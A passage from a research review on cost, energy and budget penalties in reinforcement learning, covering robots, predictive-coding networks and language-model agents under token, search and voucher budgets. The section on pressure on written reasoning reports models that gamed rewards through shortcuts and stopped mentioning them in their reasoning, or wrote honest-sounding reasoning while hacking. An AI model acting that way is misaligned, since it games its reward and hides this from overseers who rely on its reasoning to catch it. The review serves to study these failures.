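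But the energy term was not enough by itself. On perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs ended in unstable gaits, and the successful runs used slightly uneven ground. A single policy trained for all speeds learned only to walk and trot. To get all three gaits into one policy, Fu and colleagues first had to train it to imitate the three separate policies.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, traced part of the difficulty to using a fixed coefficient, which suits only a narrow range of speeds because power use rises with speed. They divided power by the robot's speed and converted this to a reward between 0 and 1. With a weight of 1 on this reward, a single policy walked at low speeds, trotted from about 1.1 metres per second, and trotted with all four feet briefly off the ground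 from about 1.7. With a weight of 0, the robot bounced at every speed. With a weight of 1.5, it stopped moving whenever the commanded speed was above 1.9 metres per second. They also needed penalties for collisions and abrupt actions, because the energy reward alone did not produce proper walking.

The largest controlled test so far reproduced the energy saving but not the changes of gait with speed. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a four-legged robot on rough simulated terrain, with 12 random seeds for most versions. They measured the cost of transport, which is energy divided by the robot's weight and the distance travelled. Adding a power penalty reduced it from 1.18 to 0.28 on flat ground and changed the gait from leaping to trotting. But the robot trotted at all speeds, perhaps because the penalty, unlike Liang and colleagues', was not divided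 by distance. The saving depended on separate limits on torque, joint speed and posture. With the power penalty but without those limits, the cost of transport was 1.53, higher than with no power penalty, because the policy exploited inaccuracies in the simulator.

It is also unclear how close these robots come to the gait that uses the least energy. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, trained one policy to use 11 gaits taken from studies of animals and compared them on seven kinds of terrain. Trotting used the least energy in only about a quarter of the combinations of terrain and speed. A robot that was free to coordinate its legs in any way did worse than the best imposed gait in most cases. It was rewarded mainly for following speed commands, so this result does not directly test an energy penalty. When Bellegarda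 and Ijspeert trained gait choice and leg control together, the policy typically settled on a single gait, much as Fu and colleagues' all-speed policy had lost its bouncing gait. A second policy, trained only to choose among the 11 gaits, learned to switch between them.

Energy may not be the main reason to change gait. Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024), in *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions*, trained a simulated robot to cross eight gaps in a row. It learned to switch from a trot to a pronk, in which all four feet leave the ground together. On flat ground, changing from a walk to a trot saved energy and made the robot harder to push over. Across both settings, only the robot's ability to avoid falling consistently improved when it changed gait. A robot might therefore learn several gaits because its task is difficult, even without an energy penalty.

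### Networks that learn to predict

Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, removed the task altogether. Their network took no actions and received no rewards. It saw sequences of ten handwritten digits in numerical order, starting from a random digit and returning to 0 after 9, and training minimised only a measure of energy:

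$$a_t = W h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad h_t = \max(0, a_t), \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert a_t \rVert_1$$

Each of the $N = 784$ units receives the brightness of one pixel, $x_t$, plus signals from the other units' previous outputs, $h_{t-1}$. The loss is the average size of the total input $a_t$ to each unit, which Ali and colleagues use to represent the energy that brain cells spend on firing and passing signals. Training can change only the connection strengths $W$, so the network can't save energy by blocking the pixel input.

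The network learned to send each unit a negative signal that cancelled the digit about to appear, and the signal became more accurate as the sequence went on. About 17 units specialised in prediction, and about 550 responded differently when a digit appeared out of order. When Ali and colleagues disabled the prediction units, energy use no longer fell over a sequence. Disabling the same number of other units made little difference. The same two groups of units appeared with colour photographs, though with only about two prediction units per network.

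The prediction is less surprising than it looks, because the loss is lowest when $W h_{t-1} = -x_t$, so a network that minimises it has to predict the next picture. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that saving energy and predicting the input differ little or not at all here. They reply that the loss does not require the network to divide the work between specialised units. This seems right, and it makes the division of labour the unexpected result.

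Some of the control networks had a penalty on unit outputs and connection strengths instead of on total input. They used almost as little energy as the original networks, but they did so through broad inhibition and did not make sharp predictions. A network can therefore use little energy without predicting much, and the structure that emerges depends on how the designer measures energy.

Two studies from 2025 extended this work. In *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025) trained twenty networks to recognise handwritten digits, ten with an energy term and ten without, changing only the term's coefficient. They then gave a network from each group the name of a digit but no picture. A recognisable image of the digit appeared in the activity of the network trained with the energy term, but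 not in the other's. However, the energy term raised the error rate from 1.83% to 2.41%, and stronger versions raised it further. The term measures the mismatch between signals from the picture and signals from higher layers, so it too comes close to directly rewarding prediction.

Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, trained a network on photographs of natural scenes, again only to minimise energy. The network received a series of overlapping patches, like the views of an eye moving around a picture, along with the direction and distance of each movement. It learned to add up the movements to track its position in the whole picture, and it used this position to predict the next patch. Disabling the 22 of its 4,096 units most closely tied to position reduced the correlation between its predictions and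 the ideal ones from 0.46 to 0.05.

Nortmann and colleagues tested the network on 2,051 new scenes, so it had learned a method rather than just memorised pictures. Networks with the same basic design did not keep track of position when trained to recognise objects or to give similar responses to successive patches of a scene, but neither goal obviously requires it. A network trained explicitly to predict the next patch would be a closer comparison, and it might well develop the same structure without being trained to save energy.

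### Precise memories where they matter

Patel and colleagues' agents pay for memory. Such an agent remembers the value of each action in each state only roughly, as a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_{sa}$. When it has to act, it draws one number from the curve for each action and picks the action with the highest number. The agent can make a memory more precise, at a price:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \lambda \sum_{s,a}\Big[\ln\frac{\sigma_{\text{base}}}{\sigma_{sa}} + \frac{\sigma_{sa}^2}{2\sigma_{\text{base}}^2} - \frac{1}{2}\Big]$$

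The bracketed term is zero when a memory is as imprecise as the baseline, $\sigma_{\text{base}}$, and grows as the memory becomes more precise. The coefficient $\lambda$ stays fixed.

Suppose the parcel robot reaches a junction where one corridor is worth 10 and the other 8. If its memory of each value has a standard deviation of 3, it picks the worse corridor 32% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 lowers this to 8%, which raises the average reward by 0.48 per visit. With the settings Patel and colleagues used for their gridworld ($\lambda = 0.2$ and $\sigma_{\text{base}} = 5$), the penalty for the extra precision is about 0.38 per episode. The extra precision is therefore worthwhile only if the robot passes the junction in at least about four episodes out of five.

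In the gridworld, an agent had to find the shortest route to a piece of cheese. Its memories first became precise near the cheese and later only along the shortest route. When Patel and colleagues moved the cheese and removed an obstacle, the agent shifted precision to the new routes, although traces of the old memories remained. They compared it with an agent that could choose only one level of precision for all its memories. Letting precision vary between memories doubled the combined objective in the gridworld and multiplied it by 1.3 in a task where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. The objective includes the memory cost, so doubling it doesn't mean that the agent earned twice the reward.

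In a planning task, the agent could explore only a limited number of positions before committing to three moves. Free allocation also earned more reward than equal precision here when the search was short, but the advantage shrank as the search got longer.

These results show that an agent with limited memory does better if it can decide where to use it, but not that the limit itself helps. An agent penalised for using memory needed 1.5 times as many episodes to learn the gridworld as an agent without the penalty, and 1.3 times as many to learn the car task. Agents that started with more precise memories also learned faster.

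A resource limit also does not guarantee that an agent will discover a good allocation. *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Tamborski and Abel, 2025) tested an agent whose designers divided 500 units of memory between a model of the world and a plan based on that model. Returns peaked at a roughly equal split, but the agent had no way to find that split itself. In a second task, the designers divided a small neural network between long-term knowledge and knowledge of the current situation. An equal split earned about 0.2 per step, while giving only 10% of the units to long-term knowledge earned about 0.3. A much larger network earned about 0.3 with any split, so careful allocation let the small network nearly match the large one.

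### Performance outside training

Kordos and colleagues provide the best evidence that a cost can help an agent in unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, the power penalty slightly reduced performance. The robot reached an average terrain level of 3.11, compared with 3.72 without the penalty, and followed speed commands a little less accurately. On a physical robot, with no further training, the order reversed:

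| Course | Completed without power penalty | Completed with power penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Ramp up, then a 10 cm platform | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 10 cm and 20 cm steps, then a steep ramp down | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The likely reason is that the leaping robot spent about a quarter of its time with no feet on the ground and could not correct timing errors while in the air. The trotting robot always had at least one foot down. To test this explanation, Kordos and colleagues added a 20-millisecond delay to the simulated controls, which had not been present when either policy was trained. The average speed error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second without the power penalty, and from 0.19 to 0.26 with it.

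The benefit is real but narrow. Both policies still walked, there were only five attempts per course, and a direct penalty for leaping might have worked as well. But the energy term did more than make the robot cautious. Given a map of the ground ahead, the robot with the penalty lifted its feet about 2.3 cm on flat ground and 5.7 cm on rough ground, whereas the robot without it lifted them high everywhere.

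Kordos and colleagues gave both versions the same training budget and number of seeds. They chose the energy coefficient after comparing several values, but put nothing in place of the energy term in the other version. A more conventional reward, with penalties on torque and abrupt movements and a bonus for keeping the feet in the air longer, achieved a cost of transport of 0.64. The power penalty therefore reduced the cost of transport by 56% compared with a reward that engineers might use, and by 76% compared with the version that had no incentive to save energy. The physical tests did not include the conventional version, so it might have coped with the steps too.

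Zhang and colleagues also found that their energy-trained networks lost less accuracy than the others when image intensity changed, probably because their connections were weaker. But saving resources can also make an agent more dependent on its training conditions. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* (2022) explains that a code that is efficient for one distribution of inputs is inefficient for others. Ali and colleagues' network saved energy because the digits always came in order, and a digit out of order made its prediction wrong.

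None of these experiments measured general ability in Legg and Hutter's sense. Doing so would require training agents with and without a cost, tuning them with equal care, and scoring them on a range of tasks without credit for saving resources. The existing results mostly concern efficiency, and an efficient agent is not necessarily restrained. On flat ground, the physical robot's joints used about half as much energy per metre with the power penalty as without it, so the robot could walk about twice as far on the same supply of joint energy.

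## Language-model agents trained under token, search and money budgets

A language-model agent uses up tokens, the words and word fragments that it reads and writes, and it may also pay for searches or give away its operator's money. Designers can limit all of these with the same kinds of terms that they use to limit a robot's use of its battery. Three studies from 2026 did so and found several of the same patterns as in the simulated robots, including the difficulty of choosing a fixed coefficient.

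### Stating the budget is not enough

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, by Tom Lamb and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford, tested two small Qwen3.5 language models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent carries out a user's request by writing Python code over several turns. The rest were from BabyAI, a gridworld described in text.

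Each episode had a budget for either steps (turns), calls to the apps, or tokens. The prompt stated the total. After every step, the program showed the agent how much was left, like the parcel robot's running count but in words. In most versions, the agent could continue after the count reached zero.

Before further training, the models handled budgets badly. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model completed 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Under token budgets, the larger model overspent in more than half of its episodes. Lamb and colleagues then trained the models on task success alone, with the same budget information in the prompt. Success improved, but compliance with the budgets stayed weak. Rewarding only task success gave the models no incentive to use the budget information. The pendulum agent that did better once it could observe its unspent budget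 had such an incentive because it was also trained with a Lagrange multiplier.

### What to deduct for overspending

The training method was a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. What the model learns about its budget therefore depends on how the rewards for those attempts compare.

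Suppose the budget is 20 steps and the model makes four attempts. It succeeds in 15 steps, succeeds in 24, gives up after 18 and fails after 30. The table shows the score for each attempt under ten reward designs. The last column shows the measured gap, in percentage points, between each design's success rate within budget and the best design's, averaged over the budgets in eight experiments.

| Reward design | Success, 15 steps | Success, 24 steps | Failure, 18 steps | Failure, 30 steps | Average shortfall |
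|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned multiplier plus linear penalty | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.75 | 2.92 |
| Zero for overspending | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear penalty on all spending | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.45 | −0.75 | 3.75 |
| S-shaped penalty on overspending | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.46 | 3.82 |
| S-shaped penalty on all spending | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.45 | −0.73 | 4.31 |
| Exponential decay after the budget | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 4.32 |
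| Minus one for overspending | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Learned multiplier alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 7.46 |
| Cut-off at the budget | 1 | 0 (cut off) | 0 | 0 (cut off) | 7.56 |
| Linear penalty on overspending | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.25 | 14.01 |

The two rows with a learned multiplier assume that it has reached its highest permitted value.

The linear penalty on overspending did worst by a wide margin, probably because it is too lenient. An agent that finishes 20% over budget still earns 0.9, and one that finishes at twice the budget or later earns 0.5, so finishing late always earns more than stopping.

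A score of minus one for overspending has the opposite problem. The four attempts then average −0.25, so the attempt that gave up after 18 steps is better than average and training makes it more likely. If overspending scores zero, the average is 0.25 and the same attempt becomes less likely. The two rules also differ when the budget is nearly gone and the agent will either finish in time, with probability $p$, or overspend if it continues. With a score of minus one for overspending, the expected score from continuing is $p - (1-p)$, which beats the zero for stopping only if $p$ is above one half. With a score of zero, the expected score is $p$, so continuing is better whenever there is any chance of finishing.

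The results fit this. The minus-one rule generally gave the highest compliance but led to fewer successes, and Lamb and colleagues suggest that the agents became hesitant near the limit. Their compliance rate counts every episode that ends within budget, completed or not, so an agent that gave up immediately would score perfectly, like the idle gridworld agents.

Cutting the agent off at the limit keeps every training episode within it, but the agent gets no practice at stopping by itself and learns nothing from what happens after the limit. Letting the attempt continue and then giving it a reward of zero worked better, although it takes more computing time. When agents trained this way exceeded the limit, they tended to do so by small amounts, even though the reward is zero for any overrun.

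### One multiplier for each budget

The learned multiplier comes from a constrained problem, but the limit applies to the probability of overspending, not to average spending:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}_\pi(C > b \mid \text{budget } b) \le \delta \quad \text{for every training budget } b$$

$R$ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, $C$ is what it spends, and $\delta$ is the share of episodes allowed to exceed the budget. Geibel described this middle ground in 2006.

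Each training budget has its own limit on how often the agent may overspend, because a single pooled limit would let the agent overspend more often on one budget by overspending less often on another. Suppose half of the episodes have a budget of 10 steps and half have 40, and the agent may overspend in 10% of all episodes. It could overspend in 20% of the episodes with the 10-step budget and in none of the others. A user who always sets a budget of 10 steps would see overspending at twice the permitted rate. Separate limits prevent this, although the agent can still concentrate its overspending on the hardest tasks.

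Each limit has its own multiplier, which rises when the agent overspends too often at that budget. An episode then scores

$$R - \Lambda_b\,\mathbf{1}[C > b]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[C > b]$ is 1 if the agent overspent and 0 otherwise, and $\Lambda_b$ is the price of overspending at budget $b$. In the version with the multiplier alone, $\Lambda_b$ can't exceed 1, so that a late success never scores less than a failure within budget. The cap also means that training can't guarantee the permitted rate, because the price stops rising even if the agent is still overspending too often.

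On its own, the multiplier did worse than giving zero for overspending. It did best when Lamb and colleagues added a linear penalty for the size of the overrun and capped each part at 0.5, but it still beat the zero rule by only 0.4 percentage points. They trained most versions with a single random seed, so a difference that small could easily be luck. The study is better evidence that overspending needs some penalty than that the penalty must be learned. The developers of large models have also chosen simple rules. According to Lamb and colleagues, the minus-one rule comes from Kimi K3, whose developers trained a separate expert for each level of effort and then combined them.

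No reward produced perfect compliance across the budgets and tasks, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cut-off.

### Budgets outside the training range

Earlier experiments with budget-conditioned agents stayed within the range of budgets used in training. Lamb and colleagues also tested step and app-call budgets outside that range. The better reward designs kept their advantage in success and compliance, both at budgets between the training values and at budgets outside them. On a harder set of AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps, the larger model's success rate kept rising as the budget increased beyond 29 steps, the largest it had trained with. The advantage also carried over, without retraining, to a set of personal-assistant tasks called ASTRA. Agents act in the same way in ASTRA as in AppWorld, so this mainly tested transfer to new tasks rather than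 new skills.

Agents trained under the three budget-based rewards adapted partly by putting several app calls into a single step. They made about 1.9 calls per step when given 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 when given 32. An agent trained on success alone made about one call per step whatever the budget. The prompt recommended combining calls, and the untrained model already did so to some extent, making about 1.45 calls per step with a budget of 15 steps. Training on success alone therefore removed the habit, while the budget-based rewards strengthened it. Combining calls is a sensible response to a step limit, but it means the limit restrains little besides steps, since 10 steps at 1.9 calls each still make 19 calls. Limiting the load on the apps would require a budget for calls. Under call budgets, however, the number of calls the agents made depended mainly on how hard the task was and changed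 little with the stated limit.

### Learning to search without reminders

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, wanted an agent that needs to be told only its total search budget, even though a running count is easy to supply in the prompt. Their agent, AnySearch, answers factual questions and can search Wikipedia a limited number of times. After its last search, it has to answer from what it knows.

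In the first of two training phases, every turn began with the number of searches remaining, used and allowed in total, and the prompt included advice to consider whether the model had enough information and whether another search was worthwhile. The budget started at five searches and fell in equal stages to one. In the second phase, the model no longer received the reminders and advice and saw only the total at the start. Budgets ranged from one to five searches, and the program more often chose those at which the model's recent accuracy was lowest.

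The environment enforced the limit, so the reward didn't have to. Instead it included a bonus for correct answers that used few searches:

$$\frac{B - n}{B} \times \Big(1 - \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}\Big)$$

$B$ is the budget, $n$ is the number of searches used, and $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest numbers used in any correct attempt at the same question. A small constant prevents division by zero. With a budget of 5, a correct answer after two searches earns $0.6 \times 0.67 = 0.4$ if the correct attempts used between one and four. The first factor penalises each search less when the budget is larger, since one search lowers it by 0.2 at a budget of 5 but by 0.125 at a budget of 8.

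The weight on this bonus was proportional to the share of attempts that answered the question correctly. The model therefore had a strong incentive to search less when most attempts succeeded, while accuracy dominated the reward when few did. In a test with Qwen3-4B, accuracy was 37.5% with this variable weight, 35.4% with the weight fixed at its maximum and 34.8% with no bonus. The bonus reduced searching without reducing accuracy, similar to the power limit's effect on most of the underwater vehicles.

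With a budget of five searches and Qwen2.5-7B as the underlying model, AnySearch averaged 43.1% accuracy across seven question sets. The best competing method, StepSearch, averaged 40.3%. BATS, which tracks the budget in the prompt but uses no reinforcement learning, averaged 22.7%.

Sun and colleagues also report accuracy and the number of correct answers per search at three budgets on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Dividing the first by the second gives the average number of searches per question:

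| Model and budget | AnySearch | StepSearch | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4 searches | 37.8%, 1.2 searches | 33.9%, 1.7 searches | 35.1%, 1.5 searches |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5 searches | 40.2%, 1.1 searches | 35.0%, 1.2 searches | 36.4%, 1.5 searches |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 6 searches | 39.8%, 1.1 searches | 38.8%, 1.4 searches | 37.5%, 1.8 searches |

AnySearch was the most accurate and used the fewest searches in all three rows, but it used so few that budgets of this size can rarely have made a difference. Raising the budget from 4 to 5 increased Qwen3-4B's accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.6 percentage points, and raising it from 5 to 6 increased Qwen2.5-7B's by 0.3.

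Sun and colleagues trained their agent on budgets of up to 5 searches, then tested it on budgets of 6 to 8. On the Bamboogle question set, its accuracy rose from about 40% at a budget of 5 to about 42% at a budget of 8, while Search-R1 levelled off at about 37%. They take this as a sign that the agent has learned to allocate searches in proportion to its budget. However, Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the rise amounts to two or three more correct answers. The evidence is also weaker because an agent that seldom needs a second search would cope with a budget of 8 without having learned anything about large budgets. A budget of one or two would test its judgement more, but the agent was trained on those.

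### Vouchers for unhappy customers

In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained agents to handle complaints about late, damaged or missing food. An agent can apologise, explain, negotiate or offer a voucher, but to limit spending it should offer vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations. A larger language model played the customers, with personalities based on real conversations, and rated each customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5 at the end. The agent's reward included this rating and marks for the quality of each reply.

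The limit applies to an average over conversations, as in a standard constrained Markov decision process. Each voucher incurred a penalty, and a version of the PID rule adjusted the multiplier. As printed, the rule adds its correction to the previous multiplier instead of calculating a new one from scratch, so the term labelled proportional accumulates like the standard update, and the term labelled derivative provides the immediate response.

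Existing models were generous. GPT-4.1 gave vouchers in 70% of conversations with difficult customers and LongCat-Flash in 93%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the effect of training on the same customers was:

| Training | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 2.13 |
| No voucher penalty | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed penalty | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| PID-controlled multiplier | 30.8% | 2.74 |

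A multiplier with a simpler update rule settled at 34.5%.

Most of the reduction in voucher use came from training without a voucher penalty, in which the model learned to resolve complaints in other ways. Adding the penalty reduced voucher use by a further 8 percentage points. Satisfaction still rose, which resembles the result for the robots that earned more reward with a cost limit than without one.

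The fixed penalty is the only entry in the table that meets the 30% limit, but Gao and colleagues present it as a failure because it suppressed vouchers too much and left customers less satisfied. They tested only one coefficient, and a smaller one might have come closer to 30%. The result shows how hard it is to guess a coefficient, as Ray and colleagues objected, but it doesn't show that a well-chosen fixed penalty would have done worse than the multiplier.

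The multiplier didn't quite keep the 7-billion-parameter agent within the limit either. The agent gave vouchers in 30.8% of conversations with difficult customers and 34.6% with easier ones, so a company that relied on the first figure would have overspent with the second group. A 14-billion-parameter agent stayed within the limit for both groups, at 27.5% and 28.7%, and had higher satisfaction scores, 3.05 and 3.21.

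The penalty is based on the number of vouchers, not their value, so it controls spending only loosely if vouchers differ in size. The customer who rates the agent is a language model, and the agent was trained to win its approval. The results may therefore not carry over to real customers, who may be harder to satisfy without a voucher.

### Training pressure on the written reasoning

Steps, searches and vouchers are easy to count, and an agent can't hide them from the program that counts them. Other unwanted behaviour, such as reward hacking, is harder to detect. In reward hacking, a model takes a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Models often mention such shortcuts in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before an answer, so developers read that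 reasoning to detect reward hacking.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on this reasoning. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

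The model's reasoning alone suggested that it was hacking less, but its solutions, which served the same role as the hidden score in the gridworlds, indicated the opposite.

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop is much larger because it measures how often the words appeared, not how many shortcuts the model mentioned at all. At the end of training, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts in its reasoning, though presumably in fewer words.

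Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible during training. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused them to decline in the first run. It is not evidence that the pressure caused the extra hacking, because models often learn more shortcuts as training goes on and the 26% rise might have happened anyway. But the pressure did fail to stop the shortcuts, and it made them harder to see.

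If the pressure amounted to a penalty on reasoning that mentioned shortcuts, the model could avoid it either by no longer taking shortcuts, which would have lowered its task reward, or by no longer writing about them, which would not. Training favours the second change because it preserves task reward. This change may be easier for some models than for others. Cheng notes that Gemini models have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do.

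A penalty that doesn't target reward hacking can still make a model's reasoning look honest while the model hacks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models that learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Some runs included a KL penalty, a common term that grows as a model's output becomes less like that of the original model. In those runs, the models still learned to hack, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This is probably because the original model would also have written honest-sounding reasoning, so writing it kept the penalty low while the hack still earned the reward.

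## What compliance in a simple task shows about alignment

If an agent is trained to maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, a fall in its cost shows that the optimisation worked, but does not by itself show that the agent is aligned. Ray and colleagues describe alignment as ensuring that an agent behaves in accordance with its user's intentions, and users presumably also want it to avoid harm in situations that never came up in training. A lower cost is some evidence that it will, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else could have lowered the cost.

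### Several rules that fit the same training

Suppose the manager adds a cost of 1 each time the parcel robot drives over a wet floor. During training, the cleaners mop only the east corridor and always put out a yellow sign. The trained robot never drives over a wet floor. It may have learned to avoid wet floors, to avoid yellow signs, or to keep out of the east corridor while the cleaners are there. All three rules lead to the same actions in training and earn the same score, so nothing in the training data favours the one the manager wanted. The robot may also have learned to stay in the lobby. A measured cost can also fall without the harm falling. In a small training run described in Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, the model wrote less about its shortcuts but kept taking them.

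Several tests can separate these possibilities:

| Test | Result that supports the intended rule | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with an unpenalised agent at equal return | The penalised agent does the same work at lower cost | Costs are equal, so the agent only does less |
| Continue training without the penalty | Cost stays low | Cost rises, so the habit depended on the penalty |
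| Move or disguise the costly object | The agent still avoids it | The agent avoids the old place or the old appearance |
| Change the limit | Spending follows the new limit | The agent keeps to its old level of spending |
| Make the agent more capable | Cost and unmeasured harm both stay low | The agent finds a harmful way to score well |

An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. The favourable results also have other explanations. For example, if cost stays low after the penalty is removed, the reason may be that careful behaviour earns as much reward as careless behaviour.

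### The same work at lower cost

Most experiments compare a penalised agent with an unpenalised one that earns more. Suppose an unpenalised robot earns 20 at a cost of 100. If somebody switched it off halfway through the shift, it would earn about 10 at a cost of about 50. If a penalised robot also earns 10 at a cost of 50, the penalty has achieved no more than switching off the unpenalised robot early would. The simulated Swimmer did much better than that, keeping 97% of its return while its cost fell by almost 90%. The four-legged Safety Gym robot that earned nothing under PPO-Lagrangian did not.

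In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) propose an acceptance test for companies that buy agents without seeing how the vendor trained them. An agent fails an episode if it does not complete its task or exceeds its cost limit. The team ran each agent for 10,000 episodes of PointGoal with a limit of 100. PPO without a penalty always completed its task but exceeded the limit in 10.6% of episodes. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in only 2.0% but did not complete its task in 5.8%, so its combined failure rate was 7.8%, not much better than that of unpenalised PPO. TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 2.9% of episodes, fewer than either unpenalised agent.

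The comparison agent also needs the same training settings as the new method. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports two sets of PPO-Lagrangian runs on a simulated racing task. The set with 40 policy-update iterations per round and a small positive starting multiplier had an average cost of 10.7. The set with 10 iterations and a multiplier that started at zero had an average cost of 108.6. A new method with a cost of 50 would look better or worse than PPO-Lagrangian depending on which set it was compared with. The two sets also used different random seeds, so nobody can attribute the gap to a single setting.

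None of the robot studies continued training after removing the penalty. If they had, the underwater vehicles would probably not have returned to jerky steering, since they saved power and followed their paths more closely without it, but a PointGoal robot that takes long detours round hazards would have gained from shortening them.

### Moving the coin

The best-known test with a moved object used a reward, not a cost. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Its skill had carried over to the new levels, but it was pursuing something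 other than the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can reach much worse states than an incompetent one.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time and an agent with standard training got it 59.1% of the time. The paper suggests that the second agent was just better at dodging monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59.1% figure might have concluded that the agent had partly learned to collect coins. Tests of cost terms need a similar baseline, because an agent that can't recognise hazards will still avoid many of them by luck.

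Separating the object's colour from its shape gave a less clear-cut result. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice is really a mistake, since the target in training was always both yellow and a line, but if the designer had wanted the agent to seek lines, it would usually have chosen the wrong object.

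Another of their games is closer to managing a budget. The agent collects keys to open chests, and it earns reward only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the extra keys. An agent that learns to save charge while charge is scarce could likewise keep hoarding it when there is plenty.

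More varied training helps, sometimes even when the added variety is small. Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. But Langosco and colleagues' agent, trained to find cheese in a maze, kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

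*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why random variation may fall short. Ordinary training maximises average return. If only one level in a thousand separates the intended goal from the wrong one, an agent with the wrong goal loses very little on average, and imperfect training may never correct it. Minimising the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return, makes rare levels matter as much as common ones. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In gridworlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than random variation, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest regret.

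### Constrained agents in new conditions

Research on cost limits has only recently begun to test agents this way. In the in-context experiments described earlier, Kwon and colleagues placed goals and hazards mainly near the centre of the map in training and near the edges in testing. The overspending rates for the navigation tasks therefore come from unfamiliar layouts, but without matching figures for the training layouts, it is unclear how much the change in layout reduced compliance.

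In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents to recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated patients with diabetes. Each agent learned from one patient and then treated others who responded differently to insulin. The researchers measured the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, and a risk index that rises when glucose is too low or too high.

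On the training patient, seven of the eight constrained algorithms met the targets of more than 80% time in range and a risk index below 5. All seven missed both targets on new patients. PPO-Lagrangian's time in range fell from 85.3% to 75.2%, and its risk index rose from 4.1 to 6.2. With constrained policy optimisation, time in range fell from 87.3% to 76.7%. The eighth algorithm's time in range was only 37% on the training patient, so it had little room to fall.

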